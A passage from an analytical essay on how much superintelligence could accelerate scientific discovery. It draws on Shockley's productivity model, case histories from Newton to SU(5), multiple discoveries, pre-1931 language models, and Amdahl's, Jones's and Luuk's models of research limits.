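Shockley, one of the boys Terman had turned away, later studied why some scientists publish many times more than their colleagues in the same laboratory. Publication counts have a long tail of very productive people. If output came from adding up many small advantages, it should follow something like a bell curve, with few people far from the average. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), Shockley proposed that the advantages multiply instead.

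He broke the writing of a paper into eight abilities. They include finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and profiting from criticism. A researcher's output P is then

P = F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈,

where each F is the researcher's strength in one of them. A person who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at all eight will publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. The logarithm of P is the sum of eight logarithms. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, so P itself has a long upper tail, as Shockley found in the laboratories' records.

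The model shows how modest differences in ability could produce vast differences in discovery, and it fits the Olympiad result that each point raises output by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. But under this model, someone who is 50 per cent better at a single step publishes only 50 per cent more, and someone who is very bad at one step publishes almost nothing, however good they are at the others. The gain from improving one ability therefore depends on the level of all the others. If greater intelligence multiplied five of the eight factors by ten and left three unchanged, output would rise 100,000-fold, but only if no factor outside Shockley's list, such as access to a laboratory, limited it.

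Shockley's publication counts are weak evidence that eight abilities multiply. Multiplying abilities would produce a skewed distribution, but so would success that attracts money and assistants, which then bring more success. Even if abilities do multiply, the counts don't show that there are eight of them. And a researcher with 26 times as many papers has not necessarily made 26 times as many discoveries.

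### Beyond the edge of the data

These findings all come from people, so any trend in them is weak evidence about minds outside the human range. *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses* points out that one quantity can keep rising with another without rising at a constant rate.

In the Olympiad data, a score one standard deviation (11 points) higher goes with about 62 per cent more citations. The maximum score is 42, so the test can't measure a mind beyond the top of the observed range. The table gives such a mind's citations, relative to those of a mathematician at the top of that range, under three rules that give the same result for the first step.

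| Standard deviations beyond the data | Each step multiplies by 1.62 | Each step adds the same amount | Each step adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 2.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 11 times | 4.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 30 | about 2 million times | about 20 times | 2.2 times |

The last row uses the 30 standard deviations from Hsu's genetic argument, although a standard deviation among Olympiad contestants is a different unit from one in the general population. Nobody in the Olympiad data falls in any of these rows, so the data can't be used to choose between the columns. A forecaster who expects explosive returns and one who expects almost none can both claim to be extrapolating the same trend.

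Differences between individuals may also overstate how much faster a whole field would move if everyone in it, or a machine, became more able. People compete for citations and prizes. For example, at most four mathematicians win the Fields Medal every four years, however able mathematicians become, and a better paper may take citations from a worse one. A talented person may also prove a theorem only a few years before somebody else would have. Agarwal and Gaule argue that other mathematicians do not easily replace lost talent, but they also cite a study in which the arrival of gifted Soviet mathematicians crowded out some American ones.

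If discovery levelled off among the most able people, that would be equally poor evidence about machines. The most able researchers have the same 24 hours as everyone else, similar working memories, and careers of a few decades, and any of these could make discovery level off among people without limiting a computer. Some problems may also require a level of ability that no human has reached. Some researchers think that students below a certain level of ability do badly in very demanding courses whatever their grades elsewhere, though only two early studies support this. If some scientific problems have a threshold like this above the highest human ability, everyone who has tried them has failed, and comparing people could not reveal the threshold.

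## What did the great unifications of science require?

Past discoveries offer evidence unavailable from studies of careers, because we can ask what delayed each discovery and whether a better mind would have made it sooner. A unification is a single theory that explains phenomena scientists had treated separately. People usually credit the unifications of physics to genius, so they are good cases for examining the value of intelligence.

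Philosophers disagree about what a unification achieves. Michael Friedman (1974) held that it reduces the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher found no good way to count such facts, and in 1981 he proposed counting patterns of argument instead, so that the most unified theory is the one that yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. The history of science only partly fits the picture both accounts suggest, in which unification is a better arrangement of existing knowledge that a good enough mind could work out by reasoning alone.

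### One law for apples and planets

In *Principia* (1687), Isaac Newton explained falling objects and orbiting planets with one law, in which every body attracts every other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. He relied on data that had taken decades to collect. From 1576 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent about twenty years recording the positions of stars and planets with large naked-eye instruments, usually to within about two arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). His assistant Johannes Kepler later found that his best model of Mars with a circular orbit missed some of these observations by eight arcminutes. Ptolemy's ancient observations, accurate only to about ten arcminutes, could not have exposed the error. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse. In 1619 he added that the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its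 distance r from the Sun.

The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens worked out that a body moving in a circle needs an inward acceleration a = 4π²r/T². Kepler's rule says that T² = kr³, where k is the same for every planet. Putting one into the other gives

a = 4π²r / (kr³) = 4π² / (kr²),

so the pull on a planet falls with the square of its distance. By 1684 Robert Hooke, Christopher Wren and Edmond Halley all suspected as much, but none of them could show what orbits such a force would produce. Newton supplied the mathematics, much of which he had invented, and general laws of motion. He also identified the force with ordinary weight. The Moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so its acceleration should be 60², or 3,600, times smaller than an apple's. That comes to about 0.0027 metres per second squared, and the Moon's orbit gives the same figure. When Newton tried a similar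 comparison in the 1660s, he was out by more than a tenth because his value for the size of the Earth was too small. Jean Picard published a much better one in 1671.

A faster calculator would have saved Kepler years of arithmetic, and a better theorist might have greatly shortened the 68 years between Kepler's third law and *Principia*. But neither could have derived elliptical orbits from Ptolemy's data, which were too imprecise. Kepler needed Brahe's observations. Brahe made them without a telescope, so a cleverer astronomer might have begun the same programme generations earlier.

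### The speed of light from jars and coils

Michael Faraday discovered in 1831 that a changing magnetic field produces an electric current, and in 1845 that a magnet can rotate the polarisation of light. The writer Ian Leslie attributes Faraday's search for such links partly to his Christian belief that apparently separate forces must have an underlying unity. Faraday pictured fields filling space but could not describe them with equations.

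James Clerk Maxwell did so in the 1860s, and added a new effect, in which a changing electric field produces a magnetic one. In his theory, disturbances in the two fields travel together as a wave. In modern notation its speed is

c = 1 / √(μ₀ε₀),

where the two constants describe the strength of magnetic and electric forces. Experimenters can measure them without using light at all. In 1856 Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had measured an equivalent quantity by discharging a Leyden jar, a glass jar that stores electric charge. Their result implied a wave speed of 310,740 kilometres per second. Hippolyte Fizeau had timed light itself with a spinning toothed wheel in 1849, and Maxwell took his result as 314,858. The two numbers differ by 1.3 per cent, and Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. Both were a few per cent too high, since the modern value is 299,792.

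In 1857 Gustav Kirchhoff calculated that electrical signals in a perfectly conducting wire would travel at about the speed of light, but he did not infer that light is electrical. Maxwell's contribution was therefore the reasoning, but it came within about six years of the measurement that made it possible, so a greater mind could not have reached it much sooner without also doing the experiment. A greater mind could have saved more time afterwards. Heinrich Hertz confirmed electromagnetic waves only in 1888, and *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) points out that Maxwell's system already contained the seed of special relativity, which Einstein did not publish until 1905.

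### Gravity as geometry

General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. The geometry it required already existed. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces with any number of dimensions in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had since developed a way to calculate with them. Einstein knew little of this until his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him with it in 1912.

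Astronomers had also left him an unexplained number. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round the Sun, and about 43 arcseconds per century of this motion had no explanation in Newton's theory. An arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute, so the discrepancy takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. General relativity gives the extra movement per orbit as

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

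where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, a the orbit's average radius and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) calls this a postdiction, since the answer was already known, but an impressive one because nothing in the theory could be adjusted to fit. An earlier draft of Einstein's theory had given 18. The first test of a new prediction came in 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun and found that its gravity bends light by about twice the Newtonian amount.

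*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses this history to argue that language models are good at finding patterns in data and are quickly mastering formal proof, but lack the essential ability to invent a new kind of explanation. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy holds that Einstein faced no crisis in the data, because astronomers had attributed Mercury's anomaly to a hidden planet called Vulcan. A system that learns only by reducing its errors would have had little reason to rethink space and time. But Einstein did face a contradiction between theories, since Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. A machine that checked theories against one another would have found the problem without any new data.

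Einstein could also have taken his reasoning further. His equations did not allow a static universe filled with matter, so in 1917 he added a constant that made one possible. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recounts how Edwin Hubble's 1929 observations of distant galaxies showed that the universe was expanding, as the original equations had implied. Someone who trusted those equations could have predicted the expansion twelve years earlier. Alexander Friedmann did publish solutions in which the universe expands in 1922.

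### The electroweak theory and two that fell short

Sheldon Glashow, Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam developed the electroweak theory in the 1960s. It treats electromagnetism and the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, as parts of one structure. They built on three decades of experiments on radioactive decay, a class of mathematical theories from 1954, and a mechanism from 1964 that lets force-carrying particles have mass. Few physicists took much notice until 1971, when Gerard 't Hooft showed that theories of this kind give finite answers. Better mathematicians might have shown this sooner.

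The theory predicted that neutrinos would sometimes bounce off matter without turning into other particles, and a team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, saw this in 1973. It also predicted the W and Z particles, each more than 80 times as heavy as a proton. CERN found them in 1983, after converting an accelerator to collide protons with antiprotons. Physicists did not find the Higgs boson, which the 1964 mechanism predicted, until 2012. The philosopher Margaret Morrison (2000) doubts that this unification provides the kind of explanation Friedman and Kitcher had in mind. The theory still has two separate force strengths, and experimenters have to measure their ratio. In Morrison's view, a theory can unify the mathematics of two forces without explaining why they are as they are.

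In 1974 Glashow and Howard Georgi went a step further with SU(5), a theory that also takes in the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. It was elegant, and explained why the proton and the electron have exactly opposite charges. It also implied that protons decay, after around 10³⁰ years on average in the simplest version, though the estimate was very uncertain. Nobody needs to wait that long, because 1,000 tonnes of water contain about 3.3 × 10³² protons. Even with a lifetime of 10³¹ years,

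3.3 × 10³² / 10³¹ = 33

of them should decay every year. A detector with several thousand tonnes of water in an Ohio salt mine began taking data in 1982 and found no decays of the main predicted kind. Later experiments have raised the minimum lifetime for that decay above 10³⁴ years. The theorists had made no mistake that a better mind could have caught by checking their algebra. Ingenuity did help with the test, however. The forces merge in SU(5) at energies more than a billion times beyond any accelerator, and physicists found a way to test the idea with a tank of water.

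From the mid-1920s until his death in 1955, Einstein searched for a unified theory that would combine gravity and electromagnetism in a single geometry, but he never found a version that worked. When he began, the neutron was unknown and physicists had no theory of either nuclear force. He also distrusted quantum mechanics and made little use of what physicists later learned about nuclei. A more capable Einstein might have changed course, or shown sooner that his approach would not work, but it is hard to see how he could have deduced the existence of the particles that CERN found in 1983.

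Even a correct theory has to wait for its test, and the wait depends on different things in each case.

| Theory | Published | A major test | Year | What the test needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's gravity | 1687 | Predicted return of Halley's comet | 1758 | A comet with a 76-year orbit |
| Maxwell's electromagnetism | 1865 | Hertz's waves | 1888 | A spark transmitter and a receiver |
| General relativity | 1915 | Bending of starlight | 1919 | A total eclipse |
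| Electroweak theory | 1967 | W and Z particles | 1983 | A converted accelerator |
| SU(5) | 1974 | Proton decay, not found | 1983 | Thousands of tonnes of pure water |

Hertz's equipment was simple enough that a cleverer experimenter might have built it in the 1860s. Nobody could have hurried the comet.

### Discoveries made more than once

If discoveries depend mostly on their prerequisites, several people should make the same discovery at about the same time. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They concluded that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will put them together. Robert Merton (1961) studied 264 multiple discoveries and thought they were the normal case. In his view, many discoverers who seemed to be the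 only ones had published before their rivals finished.

Merton still thought genius was useful. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had made at least 32 discoveries that various other people also made independently. Kelvin therefore did the work of many lesser scientists, though most of it would have been done without him. If a superintelligence were like Kelvin, it would make discoveries happen sooner without changing which ones were possible.

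Lists of multiples leave out the discoveries that nobody made. Derek de Solla Price (1963) compared science to 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples. By chance alone, about 368 apples would be reached for by exactly one man, 264 by two or more, and 368 by nobody. About three times as many would be reached for by two men as by three. Merton's collection has 179 double discoveries and 51 triple ones, a ratio of 3.5, which is fairly close to the model's 3. The model is crude, since scientists can see what others are working on and some discoveries are easier than others. But if it is even roughly right, many discoveries are within reach at any time and go unmade, and a mind that could see all of them would make them.

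General relativity is the best evidence among the cases here that one exceptional mind can make a large difference, though we can't rerun history to check. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had most of the equations of special relativity by 1905, and Einstein later wrote that the theory had been ripe for discovery. But Leopold Infeld, who worked with him in the 1930s, recalled that Einstein doubted anyone else would have found the general theory by then. Other physicists had the same data. The best-known rival theory, by Gunnar Nordström, predicted no bending of light. David Hilbert arrived at equations very similar to Einstein's in November 1915, but only after Einstein had lectured on the problem in Göttingen that summer. By the 1960s physicists could derive Einstein's equations from the quantum theory of particles, so without him the delay might have been as long as half a century.

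### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks Einstein was still very wasteful with evidence. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, a world of unusually clever people receives a message from space at one bit per second. Within five hours they notice that it roughly repeats itself from the 16,385th bit. They divide it into groups of 32 bits, see that neighbouring groups differ in only a few places, and guess that it is a picture. From a few frames they infer the physics of the senders' world. In a reply to the story, titotal quotes its boldest claim, that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. Yudkowsky allows that it might still prefer Newton's theory.

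Three frames give three positions of the apple, which are enough to calculate one acceleration. Every law that yields that acceleration near the ground fits equally well. The relativistic correction to a fall of one metre is around 10⁻¹⁶ metres, much less than the width of a proton, and no webcam could detect it. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that each frame holds millions of bits of other detail, and that general relativity is short enough to appear on any list of simple theories. It may be, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, so the list would be enormous even if very few of them described sensible theories. Nobody could use the apple's fall to choose between theories whose predictions differ by less than the camera can detect, so having general relativity on the list wouldn't be enough to show that it is right.

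Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it happens even with much better data than a webcam's. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for differences in the speed of light that the Earth's motion through the ether, a supposed medium for light waves, should cause. They found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect, whereas Einstein's theory needed no ether. Both theories fitted the measurement. Similarly, in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. He later explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he predicted, Vulcan, did not exist. His reasoning was equally good both times, and astronomers could tell the two cases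 apart only by looking through telescopes.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) makes the opposite case to Yudkowsky's with an "Archimedes argument". Luuk says Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have found relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, the observations of Brahe and Kepler, and the Michelson–Morley result. On a scale where prehistoric knowledge is step 0 and relativity is step 1,000, Luuk puts Archimedes at about 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. In Luuk's view, nobody could cover that distance in one lifetime, and a superintelligence would also have to wait for experiments. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes Adam Mastroianni making a similar point, that a super-smart AI in ancient Greece, if asked how to land on the Moon, would answer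 that the Moon is a god.

The step numbers are only illustrative, and Luuk's list mixes two kinds of prerequisite. Archimedes could not have worked out where Mars was in 1590 by thought alone, but people invented notation and calculus by thinking, and a more intelligent Archimedes might have done so too. Luuk also lists a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among the things Archimedes missed, though it required no experiments, and Luuk accepts elsewhere that mathematics is an exception. Luuk also compares people of similar ability at different times. Like the fate of Franklin's crew, this comparison shows how much knowledge matters, but not what greater ability would add. As for Mastroianni's Greeks, the philosopher Anaxagoras was already teaching in the fifth century BC that the Moon was made of earth.

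Bostrom expects a superintelligence to infer a great deal from little evidence. Luuk replies that such inferences become knowledge only when someone confirms them, which took 48 years for the Higgs boson. This may understate the value of a good prediction. CERN knew roughly what it was looking for, and a theorist who narrows 100 candidates to two saves experimenters most of their work.

### Models that have never read Einstein

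In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested testing whether an AI system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity by itself (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose assessing whether AI systems can independently rediscover other scientific breakthroughs as well. Hassabis's test requires training a new model on old text. When a current model is told to forget everything after 1911, later knowledge still appears in its answers, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes.

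Several groups have begun to do this. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late to test whether a model could discover relativity, but they suggest testing such models on later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. They have also shown their models a few short examples of Python, a programming language from decades after the cutoff, and asked for new programs. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one, talkie undid a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models do slowly better at this, but remain far behind models trained on the web.

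Models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old text learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer text also leaks into the training data, so talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the United Nations even though its text should end in 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, since a model that can recall an event from after its cutoff has probably read about it.

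For relativity, *GPT-1905* has a suitable training cutoff but only 3.3 billion parameters. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt at Hassabis's test called Machina Mirabilis. Nobody has yet shown such a model deriving general relativity. Failure by models this small is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, especially because they were trained mostly on English text and much of the physics Einstein used was in German.

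If a model with a 1911 training cutoff derived general relativity, it might already have read Einstein's central idea. Einstein realised in 1907 that a person in free fall does not feel gravity, which became the starting point of his theory, and in 1911 he published a first calculation of how gravity bends light. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, so a cutoff of 1906 would test the harder step of finding those assumptions. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also recommends testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If the systems found simple theories in those worlds and in historical tests but not in today's physics, the obstacle might lie in the remaining physics rather than in the systems.

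### Are there more unifications to find?

The science journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that researchers had already made the greatest discoveries and that their successors would mostly fill in details. Two years later astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which nobody has explained. Horgan's defenders can point out that its simplest description uses the constant Einstein added to his equations in 1917. The neurologist Steven Novella, in NeuroLogica Blog's *Peak Intelligence* (2019), expects fundamental science to get slower and slower without ever stopping, but thinks we can't tell how far along we are while this is happening. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), a published conversation, Hassabis sees little progress in more than fifty years on questions such as how gravity fits with quantum theory, and hopes AI will help.

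Quantum gravity already has candidate theories, including string theory and loop quantum gravity. Science 2.0 argues that physicists lack an experiment that favours one of them, so another candidate, even a better one, would not settle the matter. A physicist has since posted an 83-page approach written with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports mixed reactions to it. A greater mind might still help by finding a cheap test that everyone has missed, comparable to the water tanks used to test SU(5).

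The economist Noah Smith suggests in his newsletter Noahpinion that we may be looking for the wrong kind of law. He uses "cloud laws" for regularities that technology can exploit but that are too diffuse and complicated for a person to grasp or explain. His main example is language, where linguists spent decades looking for simple principles and made little progress. Language models then learned to write like people without anyone understanding quite how. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air might have similar regularities. He offers this as a reply to Chollet, who suspects that individual human intelligence is not far from its upper limit and that people can make up much of the difference with tools. A computer can use a complicated pattern whole, while a team of people has to break it into pieces small enough to explain to one another.

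Cloud laws would not be unifications in Friedman's or Kitcher's sense, because they compress very little into a form people can use. They would also depend more on memory and data than on the insight we admire in Einstein. Some systems may have no usable regularity of either kind. Stephen Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes "computational irreducibility", in which even someone who knows a system's rules must run them step by step to find out what it will do. Language was a favourable example because people had already written down an enormous amount of it. Nobody has a comparable record of the inside of a fusion reactor, and collecting one would take instruments and years of operation, much as Kepler needed Brahe's observations.

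## How much faster would research go with unlimited intelligence?

Kepler's reasoning could not replace Brahe's observations, but a better mind would have saved him years of arithmetic. To forecast how much superintelligence would speed up research, we need to know how much of the work is thinking and how much is gathering data.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treats intelligence as an economic input in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and asks which other inputs limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. An air force needs both planes and pilots, for example, so extra pilots add little if it has run out of planes. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

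### Amodei's five limits

Amodei names five things that would slow such a country down:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until the previous one has finished.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only a little further ahead.
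- **People.** Laws, clinical trials and habits all take time to change, and some of them exist for good reasons.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei thinks most of these limits weaken over time. Clever biologists might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they can now learn only from live animals, and a clever engineer might design an accelerator that supplies the missing data. The limits would therefore slow research at first, but intelligence would gradually find ways around them, except for the laws of physics. His view falls between those of Kelly, who argues that physicists can do nothing without a collider, and Bostrom, who expects a good enough thinker to get whatever it needs.

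Amodei guesses that AI could make biology at least ten times faster, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. He seems to doubt that quality of thought matters much beyond a certain point. In an interview quoted in a comment on the forum post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he questions whether a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses. He does not derive the factor of ten from anything, but other people have tried to calculate such limits.

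### Amdahl's law

The simplest calculation comes from computing. In 1967 the engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that they can share. If a fraction p of a job becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/k).

Suppose a drug study takes ten months, with four spent on reading, planning and analysis and six on observing mice. A system that thinks ten times faster would cut the four months to 0.4, so the study would take 6.4 months and be 1.56 times as fast. Instant thinking would save only 12 more days, so the study would take six months and be 1.67 times as fast.

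Amdahl's law assumes that the six months with the mice are fixed. A better planner might discover a blood test that predicts the outcome after one month, which would make the study ten times as fast. Amodei expects detours of this kind. The law can be used to calculate the speedup if intelligence does the same research faster, but not to predict whether it would find different research to do.

### Jones's model of a laboratory

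The economist Benjamin Jones has extended this reasoning to research budgets. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. The rate of progress is a kind of average of the output r at each task:

progress ∝ (mean of r^θ)^(1/θ).

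The complementarity parameter θ sets how strongly weak tasks hold back strong ones. When θ = 1, overall output is an ordinary average of the task outputs, so strong performance on one task can make up for failure at another. When θ = −1, it is a harmonic average, as in Amdahl's law. If two equally important tasks both have an output of 1 and one of them becomes infinitely productive, the ordinary average becomes infinite but the harmonic average rises only to 2. As θ becomes more negative, overall output approaches that of the weakest task.

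A laboratory in the model has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks in the best possible way. Let s be the share of the budget that goes on machines, and suppose AI takes over some human tasks, leaving people with a fraction ρ of those they do now. Even if machines become infinitely productive at everything they do, research speeds up by at most

(ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

Labour accounts for around two thirds of research spending in American and international statistics, so Jones usually takes s to be one third. With θ = −1, b is one half and the exponent is −2. If machines become infinitely good at their present tasks but don't take over any others, ρ is 1 and the limit is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25.

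That 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5. Making the machines' tasks effortless speeds up the research as a whole by a factor of 1/(2/3) = 1.5, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory also no longer spends a third of its budget on machines, so it can afford 1.5 times as much human work on everything else.

Taking over human tasks makes far more difference. If AI also takes over 25 per cent of them, the limit rises to 4, and at 90 per cent it rises to 225. The table also gives the limits for other values of θ, with s at one third throughout.

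| θ | No human tasks automated | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.4 times | 8 times | 27 times | 3,375 times |
| −1 | 2.25 times | 4 times | 9 times | 225 times |
| −2 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5.2 times | 58 times |
| Extremely negative | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times | 15 times |

A tenfold acceleration like the one Amodei expects in biology is therefore impossible with θ = −1 unless AI takes over slightly more than half of human researchers' tasks. Beyond that point, the productivity machines need falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. Jones calculates that to speed research up tenfold, machines need to become about 100 times more productive if AI takes over 60 per cent of human tasks, but only about ten times more productive if it takes over 80 per cent.

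### What the limits leave out

The largest numbers in the table are probably too high even if θ is right, because they depend on every machine becoming infinitely productive, including the telescopes and centrifuges. Jones also considers the case where AI can do only half of the machine tasks, which lowers the limit from 2.25 to 1.44. The same assumption reduces the largest numbers much more. With 90 per cent of human tasks automated, people account for 0.1 × 2/3 of the original budget and the equipment that AI can't improve accounts for another 1/2 × 1/3. These add up to 0.233, so the limit is 0.233^(−2), or about 18, instead of 225.

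Part of each gain comes from moving money to the tasks that remain, and Jones assumes that a laboratory can do this without driving up wages. One laboratory probably can, but if all of them tried to hire 50 per cent more researchers at once, they would not find enough people. When AI takes over most human tasks, many of the extra researchers could be people whose old work it now does, but only if they are as good at the new work, which Jones assumes for simplicity. On the other hand, the limits are for a given amount of spending, and a society that found research more rewarding might spend more on it.

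All these figures also describe the first effect of better AI. If progress gets harder as it goes on, the gain shrinks over time.

Jones points out that even a factor of 1.44 would raise productivity growth from 1.8 per cent a year to 2.6 per cent. Over 150 years, the slower rate multiplies living standards by about 15 and the faster one by nearly 50. To reach the faster rate, research would have to speed up across much of the economy, because industries with slow progress hold back overall growth just as slow tasks hold back a laboratory.

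### Where the value of θ comes from

Everything in the table depends on θ, and Jones takes θ = −1 from a study of people. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) compared the impact of papers and patents with the track records of the people behind them, in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that a team's weaker members had more influence on the result than its stronger ones. Every field appeared to have a θ below zero, with a median of about −1.

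Jones says in a footnote that the same analysis would apply to machines. It might, but team members differ from one another far less than a superintelligence would differ from all of them, and it is hard to infer the limits from small differences. Doubling one of two equally important inputs raises output by 33 per cent if θ is −1 and by 41 per cent if θ is 0. Those two results could be hard to tell apart in noisy data on real teams. But if the same input becomes infinite, output only doubles in the first case and grows without limit in the second. The formula also assumes that θ stays constant from a slightly better colleague to an infinitely good machine, which nobody can check with data on people.

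Replacing a colleague also differs from replacing a task. A weak co-author may hold back a paper by making mistakes that nobody else catches. An AI system that does one task superbly might also check the other tasks and improve the weak ones. Or it might do its own task so fast that nobody can keep up with the results. The study of teams can't show which of these is more common.

Jones has some evidence about how machines affect research. His computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix of the kind economists use in statistical work, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up by anything like the same factor. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made enormous progress on one step in drug design without making the whole process much faster. The economist Bronwyn Hall adds that computers transformed particle physics but left people with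 a large share of the important tasks, partly because new tools create new work.

These examples are good evidence that vastly improving one step of research doesn't necessarily vastly improve the whole. They are weaker evidence about systems that could take over most of the steps, since people still have to decide what a calculator should calculate. We also don't know how slowly economics would have moved without computers, and some of its questions might have been impossible to study.

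### Choosing better hypotheses

Luuk, who used Archimedes to argue that relativity had to wait for earlier knowledge, calculates a different limit. Instead of dividing research into tasks, Luuk treats it as a search. A researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, a fraction r of which would lead to progress, and chooses one to test. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, the researcher picks the best one available. Otherwise the choice is random. The chance that a test is productive is therefore

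β + (1 − β)r.

If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, a researcher with β = 0.1 succeeds 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 per cent of the time. A perfect chooser, with β = 1, succeeds every time, so it is 5.3 times as fast. If almost none of the hypotheses are productive, the researcher's success rate drops to about 10 per cent, and the perfect chooser is almost 10 times as fast. Its advantage can't exceed 10, the ratio of the two values of β.

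In Luuk's simulation of physical research, where each test took 100 units of time, an agent with β = 0.9 needed 979 units on average to make all the available discoveries. One with β = 0.1 needed 8,753, or 8.9 times as long. The ratio fell to 1.8 when most of the knowledge was already in place and the pool held no deliberately useless hypotheses. Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects sudden breakthroughs, because intelligence helps most when nearly every hypothesis fails, but in physical science those problems need slow tests.

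Luuk also added mandatory approvals at ten important steps. In a digital setting with fast tests, they cut the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 to 2.8. That agent wasted very little time, so most of the time it still needed was spent waiting for approval. Amodei's fourth limit could therefore matter more as AI improves, unless people also change the rules.

The ceiling of 10 is much less informative than it looks, because it follows from setting an ordinary researcher's β at 0.1, a value Luuk did not measure, and from treating intelligence as a probability, which can't exceed 1. When Luuk lowered the weaker agent's β to 0.009 and 0.0009, the ceilings for an agent with β = 0.9 rose to 100 and 1,000. That agent's advantage in the physical simulation was 55 and 82.

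It is also odd to give a researcher the same β for every problem. Luuk cites an estimate that there are about 10³³ drug-like molecules. No chemist has a one in ten chance of picking the best one, and on a hard enough problem a human's β might be so close to zero that the ratio sets no practical limit.

Luuk's stronger result is that choosing hypotheses better can't reduce research time below a minimum. Even the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time, because about nine discoveries had to be confirmed one after another at 100 units each. Choosing better tests might shorten this, but Luuk's agents have no control over their tests. Each of their tests examines a single hypothesis, gives a yes or no, and takes the same time whoever designs it.

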